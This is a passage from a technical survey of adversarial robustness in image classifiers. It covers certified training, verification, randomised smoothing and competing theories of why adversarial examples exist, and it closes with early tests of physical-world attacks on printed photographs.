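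Each guarantee applies to one image, one norm and one budget. A certificate for a photograph of a cat at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 doesn't cover the same photograph at 3/255, a rotated copy, or another photograph of the same cat. Certified accuracy on a test set therefore only estimates how often a proof will succeed on similar images.

Proofs also depend on software. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so two programs running the same network can assign different classes to an image very close to the decision boundary. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* and also count the verifiers' own errors. The winning verifier gave one answer that was wrong or lacked the required evidence, and the fourth-placed verifier gave 94 such answers.

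### Interval bound propagation

The simplest verifier is interval bound propagation (IBP). It starts with the range each pixel value can take and computes the range of each neuron, layer by layer, up to the logits.

In a small example, a layer has two inputs, x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.4, and the attacker has a budget of 0.1. The layer's two neurons compute h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The margin of the true class over the only other class is h₁ − 2h₂.

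| Quantity | Lowest | Clean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| x₂ | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| h₁ | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| h₂ | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Margin | −0.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

IBP's lower bound on the margin combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which gives 0.9 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.1, so IBP can't certify this input. But h₁ is lowest when x₁ is 0.6 and h₂ is highest when x₁ is 0.8, so no single input gives both values. The true minimum margin is 0.1, so the network is robust here and the proof fails only because the bound is loose. With a budget of 0.05, IBP's lower bound is 0.2 and the proof succeeds.

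A tighter verifier tracks how the neurons depend on the inputs. Both neurons stay positive in this example, so the margin is −x₁ + 3x₂, and its minimum is exactly 0.1. A neuron whose input can be either positive or negative is called unstable. It is harder to handle because the verifier has to enclose its bent response between straight lines, which adds error.

The share of images certified can depend heavily on the verifier. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig et al., 2026) tested three methods on one small MNIST network. A method based on straight-line bounds certified 12% of images. The paper's own method, which also tracks selected products of neurons, certified 52% and took about 19 seconds per image. A method that tracks all such products certified 86% but took five and a half hours per image. PGD failed to find an adversarial example for 90%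 of images, so the share on which the network is robust lies between 86% and 90%.

### Training on the bound

Certified training replaces the attack in the min-max objective, which can only underestimate the worst-case loss, with a bound that can only overestimate it:

loss under attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from the lowest margins.

In the example, the clean loss is 0.47, the worst-case loss is 0.64 and the IBP loss is 0.74. An attack that stopped early, at a margin of 0.2, would give a loss of 0.60. Training that lowers the IBP loss to 0.3 guarantees that the worst-case loss is at most 0.3, while lowering the loss under attack gives no such guarantee.

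Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that the loose bounds from interval bound propagation (IBP) can still train large networks. IBP bounds are often loose for ordinary networks, but a network trained on them adapts until they become tight. Computing the intervals takes only two forward passes, far fewer than a PGD attack. Training starts with the clean loss alone, then gradually raises the perturbation budget and the weight of the interval loss. According to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019), the difficulty is finding a schedule that works on a new dataset, which can take many experiments.

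Loose bounds reduce accuracy because training has to compensate for the verifier's errors as well as make the network resist attacks. In the example, training would keep changing the weights to raise the margin of −0.1, although no attack could succeed. The intervals widen over many layers, and keeping them narrow restricts the weights the network could use to tell similar classes apart.

In practice, training with tighter bounds has produced worse networks than training with IBP, even though tighter bounds should reduce accuracy less. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite an explanation from earlier work, which is that tighter bounds make the loss surface discontinuous and harder to optimise.

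### Combining attacks with bounds

Hybrid methods train on a loss between the two extremes. MTL-IBP, for instance, uses

(1 − α) · (loss under PGD) + α · (IBP loss).

If α = 0.1 and the attack finds the worst case, the loss in the example is 0.65. This loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so training alone doesn't prove the network robust, and a tighter verifier has to certify it afterwards. SABR instead computes intervals for a small box around the adversarial example, so they are narrower than intervals for the whole budget.

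Lowering α improves both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. In Melis and colleagues' tests, it also raised certified accuracy at first, but lowering α further made the network too hard to verify, and certified accuracy collapsed.

Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) trains the new network to match the teacher's internal features. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains it to match the probabilities the teacher gives for clean images, even when the new network receives attacked versions. The table gives the clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 that Melis and colleagues list.

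| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.3% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 35.3% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 35.4% |
| De Palma's method | 81.6% | 64.6% | 55.1% | 35.5% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |

At a budget of 2/255, the hybrids improved on pure IBP by about eight or nine points in certified accuracy and ten or more in clean accuracy. Certified accuracy at 8/255 has hardly changed, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks are fundamentally limited at this budget.

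SortNet does not use ReLU, and its architecture guarantees that no logit changes by more than the largest change to any pixel value. The margin between the top two logits can therefore shrink by at most 2ε, so any image whose margin exceeds 2ε is certified without further calculation. SortNet works best at ε = 8/255 but does much worse than the hybrids at 2/255.

### Verifying a network after training

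When the first bounds are too loose to prove robustness, a complete verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one for positive inputs to the neuron and one for negative inputs. The neuron is linear in each case, so the bounds become tighter. If a case remains unproven, the verifier splits it at another neuron. This procedure is called branch and bound. Given unlimited time, it always finds either a proof or an adversarial example, but 30 rounds of splitting can produce a billion cases.

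Verifiers usually run out of time on adversarially trained networks. De Palma gave a verifier up to 600 seconds per image on the teacher networks. The CIFAR-10 teacher for 8/255 withstood AutoAttack on 41.6% of the test images, but the verifier certified none of the first 500. For 2/255, the figures were 73.3% and 1.2%. On Tiny-ImageNet at 1/255, the teacher withstood AutoAttack on 34.2% of images and the verifier certified 17.4%, so proofs become feasible when the perturbation budget is small enough. Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, report certifying 94% with PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks at small perturbations, but we can infer little from this about 8/255.

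Networks trained for certification have fewer unstable neurons, but larger ones can still be hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe two MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10, tested at a perturbation size of 2/255 with 1,000 seconds per image. The smaller network had 66.0% certified accuracy with 6.6% of images unresolved, while the wider one had 60.3% with 14.3% unresolved. The wider network may be just as robust, since its robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the smaller one.

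Verifiers are improving. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes a technique that discards parts of the input region already proved safe, which can greatly reduce the number of cases to check. The technique is part of α,β-CROWN, the program that won the verification contest in 2025 and 2026. In 2026 it solved 3,164 problems in the main track, compared with 3,108 for the runner-up, a "vibe-coded" program called Vibecheck. But the transformers in the contest had only two or three layers, making them far smaller than the adversarially trained transformers with the best scores, and they were tested with a budget of only 1/255.

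Some of the largest recent gains are for ℓ2 budgets. Older tools enclose the round ℓ2 region in a box. For a CIFAR-10 image, the box's corners are √3,072, or about 55, times as far from the image as the budget allows. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds that account for the round shape. On a network with 2.5 million weights, it certified 63.5% of 200 images, compared with 6% for the best earlier tool of this type. The network still classified 72.5% correctly under the PGD attack, so no method could have certified more than that.

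Chiu and colleagues' result doesn't show that ordinary adversarially trained networks can now be verified. They had retrained their networks so that the output changes only slowly with the input, and a crude calculation from each layer's maximum effect already certified 47.5%. The ℓ2 budget was also just 8/255, which an attacker would use up by changing a single value by 8 grey levels.

### The gap between certified and attacked accuracy

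A network's certified accuracy can be close to its accuracy under attack while the network is still much less robust than another that has no certificates. The table compares CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, with accuracy under attack measured by AutoAttack. CROWN-IBP is a 2020 training method that uses both intervals and linear bounds. Its figures and those for the last network come from RobustBench, and the others come from Melis and colleagues.

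| Network | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |
| AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| AD-CERT's adversarially trained teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| Best adversarially trained network | 93.68% | 73.71% | Unknown |

The two bounds for CROWN-IBP differ by only 40 of the 10,000 test images, so its true robust accuracy is known almost exactly. The best adversarially trained network withstands AutoAttack on more than twice as many images, but its robustness on them has not been proven. Melis and colleagues based their estimate of "about 0%" for the teacher on just ten images, none of which they could certify in 1,000 seconds each. De Palma's larger test is consistent with that estimate.

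The need for certificates explains only part of the 37-point difference in attacked accuracy between AD-CERT and the best network. AD-CERT and its teacher have the same seven-layer architecture, and the teacher leads by only five points under attack, though by 20 on clean images. The other 32 points are the best network's lead over the teacher. That network is far larger and was trained on 300 million synthetic images. Certified training can't easily scale up in the same way, because bounds loosen as networks get deeper. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep-learning theory, explains that the simplest bounds multiply the worst case of one layer by that of the next.

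### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid following bounds through the network. Their method adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy with an ordinary network, and returns the most common label. This majority vote is a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier. If the top class has probability pA under the noise and the runner-up has pB, the vote cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

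R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The formula holds for any network because a small shift of the image changes the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. The worst-case network has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. With pA = 0.9, that boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the image. If the attacker moves the image by 0.3, pA falls to 0.75 at worst, and the top class still wins. At 0.64 it falls to 0.5, and the vote is tied. Gradient masking can't inflate this certificate because the proof uses only the probabilities of the labels.

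Nobody can compute pA exactly, so the method estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a lower bound on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence. Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, a risk that certificates from interval bounds don't have. Using fewer copies lowers the provable radius. If every copy gets the same label at σ = 0.5, the radius is 1.9 with 100,000 copies but only 0.75 with 100.

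The noise lowers accuracy because the underlying network must recognise the object through it. With σ = 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 128 grey levels. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Salman and colleagues raised this to 56% in the same year with adversarial training. They searched for a perturbation that lowers the average probability of the true class over several noisy copies of an image, then trained the network on noisy copies of the perturbed image.

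A denoiser can remove much of the noise before classification, so an existing classifier needs no retraining. According to *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), diffusion models have given the best results in this role. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model and a pretrained classifier to reach 71% at the same radius. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and classifier together count as one network.

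The denoiser can remove the wrong amount of noise, which leaves images unlike those the classifier was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier adversarially against these errors and reports higher certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) notes that smoothing can still certify only small attacks and that it lowers accuracy on clean images. In a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image, changing every colour value by only a third of a grey level reaches an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 allows every value to change by twelve times as much.

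## Theories of why adversarial images exist

Researchers take two approaches to explaining why tiny changes to an image fool networks. Some prove theorems about artificial data that they can describe exactly, though the results may not apply to photographs. Others propose a mechanism and test it on trained networks, but the mechanism may be wrong. Most of these theories also predict something about adversarial training, so they can be partly checked.

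### A theorem on accuracy against robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that for some data no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Their artificial data have two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input consists of:

- One strong feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise.
- d weak features, each with normal noise of standard deviation 1 around a mean of ηy, where η is small.

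With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the class only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who may change every value by 2η = 0.06 can shift all their means to the other side of zero. The weak features then point to the wrong class just as reliably, while the strong feature hardly changes.

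Suppose p = 0.95 and the classifier has 1% error on clean inputs. The strong feature is misleading in 5% of inputs, and the classifier can afford to get at most a fifth of these wrong. When the two kinds of feature disagree, it must therefore follow the weak ones at least 80% of the time. An attack on one of the other 95% of inputs creates exactly this kind of disagreement, except that now the weak features are wrong. The classifier gets at most 20% of these inputs right, and 20% of 95% is 19%. (Inputs with a misleading strong feature can't raise this limit, because withstanding attacks on them would require more errors on clean inputs.) In general,

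robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p),

where δ is the error on clean inputs. At 4% error the limit is 76%. At 5% it is 95%, which a classifier reaches by using only the strong feature.

This limit comes from the data distribution itself, so more training data can't remove it. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, for a standard type of linear classifier, ordinary training gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% for both. The theory predicts that adversarial training is necessary and that it reduces accuracy by the amount the weak features would have added. Robust networks do lose clean accuracy on real benchmarks, which fits this prediction, but other theories also predict a loss.

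### Real image classes are far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images don't have this problem. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distances they found, excluding a few duplicated or very noisy images.

| Data | Usual budget | Between training images | From test to training images |
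|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

If all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r. It measures the distance from an input to the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. An attacker who moves an image by less than r leaves it within r of its own class and more than r from every other. For CIFAR-10, r would be about 27 grey levels, more than three times the change attackers are usually allowed. The theorem by Tsipras and colleagues doesn't apply to such data, because the normally distributed noise in their data has no upper limit, so their classes overlap.

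This proof shows that a robust classifier exists, but not that training can find it. Constructing it would require knowing every image each class could contain, and a training set has only a sample. The distances were also measured only between photographs in the dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues found that people assigned some attacked images within 8/255 of the original to another class, although no two CIFAR-10 photographs of different classes are that close.

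Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They wrote that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may get their accuracy from fragile features and lose some of it when robust training removes those features. That leaves open whether better training could avoid the loss.

Yang and colleagues think so, because adversarially trained networks generalise poorly. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images but only 83.5% of clean test images. Under a ten-step attack, it correctly classified 93% of training images and 44% of test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to improve generalisation, raised the robust accuracy of one TRADES network from 48.6% to 52.3% without lowering its clean accuracy, but did not improve the robust accuracy of the PGD-trained network. The later experiments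 with synthetic images support their view more strongly, since clean and robust accuracy rose together.

### Robustness needs more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that a classifier can need many more training examples to be robust than to be accurate. Their data have two classes centred at θ and −θ in d dimensions. A typical entry of θ has size 1, and each value in an example also contains normal noise with a standard deviation σ of up to about d^¼, so the noise in a single value can exceed the signal. One training example is still enough to train a linear classifier with 1% error, because the signal adds up over all d values while much of the noise cancels out.

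An attacker can exploit the noise that the classifier has learned. If the classifier's weights are the average of n examples, they equal θ plus noise of size σ/√n. The margin on a clean input is about d. As in the earlier linear calculation, an attack lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is roughly ε · d · σ/√n when the noise dominates. This reduction stays below d only if n is larger than about ε²σ², or ε²√d at the highest noise level. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can succeed with far fewer examples. The value of √d is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a typical ImageNet image, but these are only rough guides because the theorem leaves out constants.

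According to this theory, adversarial training should keep improving with more data long after clean accuracy has levelled off. Schmidt and colleagues saw this pattern on the house numbers, and extra photographs and synthetic images later raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) showed that the extra images need no labels. It split the error under attack into two parts. One part measures whether the answer is right, and the other measures whether it stays the same under attack, which can be checked without the label.

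Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved for two kinds of artificial data that more training data can widen the gap in clean error between adversarially trained and ordinary models. They also worked out when, if ever, the gap begins to shrink.

The need for extra data also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues found that when every value is either +1 or −1, linear classifiers still need many more examples, but classifiers that first threshold each value don't. This helps explain why thresholding protects so well on MNIST.

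### Boundaries in high dimensions

Another group of theorems relies on concentration of measure, the fact that in high dimensions almost every point lies close to the edge of any large region. Suppose a classifier assigns one hemisphere of a sphere in 3,072 dimensions to a single class. All but about one in seven million points on the sphere lie in that hemisphere or within a tenth of the radius from it. At least as many points lie in or equally close to any other region that covers at least half the sphere. Therefore, if a class covers half the sphere or less, almost every point in it is close to a point with a different label.

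Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended this argument to images, whose values lie between 0 and 1. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of all possible images. The probability that a random image from this class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε, is at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

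U is the highest density of the class, where 1 means its images are spread evenly over all possible images. If U = 1, at least 93% of images would be vulnerable at a distance of ε = 0.5, whatever the training method. But randomised smoothing has certified 71% of ImageNet photographs as robust at this distance, so real photographs can't be spread this evenly.

Photographs occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible images, so U is enormous. Even if a class only restricted each of the 3,072 values to half its range, U would be at least 10^925, and the formula would guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18. Two random images of this size are typically only 23 apart. The formula is also useless at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, where it gives a negative probability even with U = 1.

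Other theorems of this kind make different assumptions. As Shafahi and colleagues describe them, Gilmer and colleagues studied artificial data on two concentric spheres, and Fawzi and colleagues assumed that a generator makes images from random normal vectors. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) describes other work that starts from a classifier that makes some mistakes and shows that most inputs lie near a misclassified one. In these results, a "small" change means a small average change per pixel, and this average shrinks as images get larger. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the data distribution matters more than the number of dimensions.

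*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) needs no assumption about photographs, because it considers only noisy copies of an image. If a classifier gets 1% of the copies wrong when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, at least half of the copies must lie within an ℓ2 distance of 0.23 from an error, while the noise itself moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.5. To make noisy images robust, adversarial training therefore has to make errors in random noise extremely rare. The paper reports that the benefit of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 comes mainly from fewer errors in noise.

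### "Most" convolutional networks

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a theorem about networks rather than data, where "most" refers to untrained networks with random weights. For a given input, one gradient step of a fixed length has at least a 95% chance of changing a random network's answer. If most input values are not close to zero, the step is about 1/√N of the input's length, multiplied by a constant that depends on the network's design, where N is the number of values. For a CIFAR-10 image, 1/√N is about 1.8%. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) had already proved that such perturbations exist, but at a larger distance from the input and without a method for finding them.

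The proof shows that the network's output is probably no larger than some constant a, that its gradient probably has a length of at least C, and that the gradient probably changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. If all three hold, moving against the gradient over that distance lowers the output by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3, which is enough to change its sign.

The theorem covers networks with two classes, random weights, a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, so it excludes ReLU. It doesn't predict the effects of adversarial training, because random weights don't represent the changes that training makes. It does suggest that networks are vulnerable even before training.

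### Fragile but useful features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that photographs contain something like the weak features of the first theorem. They define a feature as a function f of the image, and call it useful if y · f(x) is positive on average and robust if this average stays positive after an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation for each image. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any useful feature, even one that is not robust.

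They tested whether fragile features alone are enough to learn a task:

1. Take a training photograph, such as a cat, and choose a class at random, such as "ship".
2. Perturb the photograph slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a ship. People still see a cat.
3. Label the result "ship", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

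In a second version, each class always received the same wrong label, so every cat might be labelled "dog". The table gives accuracy on the unaltered test images.

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Almost all the training labels look wrong to a person, yet the new network did far better on CIFAR-10 than the 10% expected from guessing. The second version is more convincing because a network that had learned the visible features would call every cat in the test set a dog, so its correct answers must come from what it learned from the perturbations.

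In the opposite experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built images that kept only the features an adversarially trained network uses, then trained a new network on them in the ordinary way. This network was considerably robust even though its training included no adversarial images. When they built the images from an ordinary network's features, a network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

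By this account, adversarial training works because it stops the network from relying on fragile features, but the network also loses whatever accuracy those features provided. In a worked example with two normally distributed classes, adversarial training leaves the estimated class centres unchanged but overestimates the noise in the fragile directions, so the classifier relies on them less.

Several critics have found gaps in this explanation. Gabriel Goh showed that in the random version a small part of the accuracy could come from robust features that leak in with the perturbation. This objection doesn't apply to the second version, where robust features point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks and can't be used to teach a new network to classify. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases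 adversarial bugs, or blind spots in one set of weights. Removing them should not reduce accuracy, since they contain no information about the class. Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes exist and claim only that fragile features are enough to cause vulnerability.

Other critics question what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if fragile features were as useful as natural ones, networks should be able to learn good general representations from fragile features alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile features are small parts of things people also recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a defence could not remove the fragile features without also affecting meaningful ones.

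### Superposition

A second explanation attributes adversarial images to how networks store features. A layer can represent a feature as a direction in its activations. If it stores more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, the directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature also slightly activates or suppresses others. On normal images, few features are active at once, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can change many features slightly so that their interference adds up. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 raises the target by 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5.

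Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. They trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When features were active less often, the networks stored more of them and generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced superposition, so in these networks changing either property changed the other. But adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest, so the amount of superposition can't be the whole explanation.

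In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training affects superposition, not whether superposition affects robustness. They compared ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained on ImageNet with different budgets, using sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of active features. The reconstructions were better for the more robust networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but the fragile-features account offers one. A network that has stopped using fragile features has fewer features to store, so its activations would be easier to reconstruct even if superposition had never caused its vulnerability.

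Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, could predict the perturbation itself. In a small linear network that stores more classes than it has hidden dimensions, the most effective ℓ2 perturbation for changing class j to class k is

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w_k − w_j),

where W maps the input to the hidden layer, and w_j and w_k are the directions that represent the two classes. Perturbations found by PGD matched this formula closely, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at all. The theory also accounts for transfer. When the training data forced separately trained networks to arrange their features in the same way, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% when the arrangement was left to chance.

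The evidence is weaker for image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. They used the overlap between class directions to predict how each attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Strong weight decay, which can reduce the number of dimensions a network uses, raised the correlation back to 0.79. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks usually have more than ten dimensions at that point and are still completely vulnerable, so overlap between class directions in the last layer can't be the main reason for their vulnerability. Interference in earlier layers might also matter, but these experiments didn't measure it. Stevinson and colleagues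 conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

Both groups' results suggest why adversarial training might reduce accuracy and work better in larger networks. If robustness requires less superposition, a robust network can store fewer features than a less robust network of the same size. Stevinson and colleagues leave open how adversarial training changes the arrangement of features.

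### The dimension of a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that networks accept far too many images as members of each class. They study the set of all images to which a network gives a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample from this set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the confidence passes 90%. They then measure how many dimensions the samples span, mainly with the participation ratio,

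(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance of the samples in direction i. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network the ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. (The paper's opening figure compares 3,060 with 20, but these numbers come from different methods.) On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a ratio of over 130,000 out of 150,528. The argument is that if the "cat" set extends in nearly every direction, every image of a dog must be close to it.

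Salvatore and colleagues then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. In the more robust networks, the class sets had lower dimensions and were further from random noise. The most robust network still had a ratio of about 250. Nearly all samples looked like noise, but a few from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that adversarial training lowers the dimension, but that full robustness will require lowering it much further.

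The correlation doesn't show that high dimension causes vulnerability, for several reasons:

- None of the networks was trained to have a lower dimension. Adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robustness separately.
- The two measurements overlap. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change to random noise, the samples are still almost pure noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions. A high ratio may then just be another sign that the network is easy to fool.
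- The 90% threshold is stricter for robust networks, which are typically only 60% to 70% confident on photographs they classify correctly. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident.
- Photographs aren't the right comparison for the network's set. People also recognise a cat in a picture with faint noise, so the set of images that people call cats extends in every direction too.

The effect is also too small for high dimension alone to put most images within the attacker's reach. In the paper's simplified model, where the class set is an ellipsoid, raising the set's dimension to the maximum reduces its typical squared distance to a random image from about 500 to 50, but an attack with the usual budget can cover a squared distance of only 3. One of the 18 networks had 43% robust accuracy with ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, so substantial robustness is possible at a high dimension.

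### Experiments that could decide between the theories

Many of these accounts can be true together. Photographs may contain fragile features, networks may store them in superposition, and training sets may be too small to show which features are reliable. The existence proof by Yang and colleagues is compatible with all three, since it doesn't show how to train the classifier.

The dispute over lost accuracy depends on whether the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary networks closes as training data grow. If the gap shrinks towards zero, the loss came from limited data or poor training. If it levels off well above zero, the trade-off described by Tsipras and colleagues may be real for photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will plateau, but that wouldn't settle the dispute, because invalid images could also cause a plateau.

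The explanations based on fragile features, superposition and high dimension predict different results for networks trained without adversarial images. Researchers could train several networks on the same photographs, reducing interference between features in some and the dimension of the class sets in others, and then attack them all with AutoAttack and tailored attacks. If less interference made networks robust while they still used the fragile features, superposition would be the better explanation. If only a lower dimension helped, that would support Salvatore and colleagues' explanation. If neither helped until the networks stopped using fragile features, the cause would lie mainly in the data. The toy experiments can't replace this test, because their artificial inputs lack the kind of fragile features found in photographs. Gorton and Lewis say they know of no way to control superposition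 directly in a real network.

Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, tried something similar on a small scale. They trained each layer to keep images of the same class close together and different classes apart, without using adversarial examples. On MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10 images, the resulting networks were more robust than ordinary ones. But the main tests used only FGSM and random noise, so they are weak evidence of robustness.

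## Tests on physical objects and deployed systems

In nearly all the experiments so far, the attacker gave the classifier a digital file and controlled every pixel value. Someone who wants a car to misread a stop sign can usually change only the sign, which the car's camera sees from changing distances and angles and in varying light. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list further limits. Printers reproduce colours imperfectly, and a camera may not register a very faint change. The system may also crop and resize the picture in ways the attacker doesn't know, compare many frames of video, and use several models in sequence, such as one that finds objects and another that tracks them.

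The attacker also gains some freedom, because a physical change doesn't have to be faint. People are used to stickers and graffiti on road signs, and many systems run with nobody watching.

### Printed photographs

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether small perturbations survive being printed and photographed. They attacked Inception-v3 with full knowledge of its weights and printed the images on an office printer. They then photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light, pointing the camera almost straight at the page. Each combination of attack and budget used 102 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures. The table shows accuracy with a budget of 16/255.

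| Attack | Digital file | Photograph of the print |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79–85% | 71–80% |
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Basic iterative method | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% |

The attack that worked best on the digital files was the least effective on the photographs. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks depend on subtler patterns, which printing and photography destroy more easily. In a separate test on digital images, blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of the iterative attacks, while changes in brightness and contrast had little effect.

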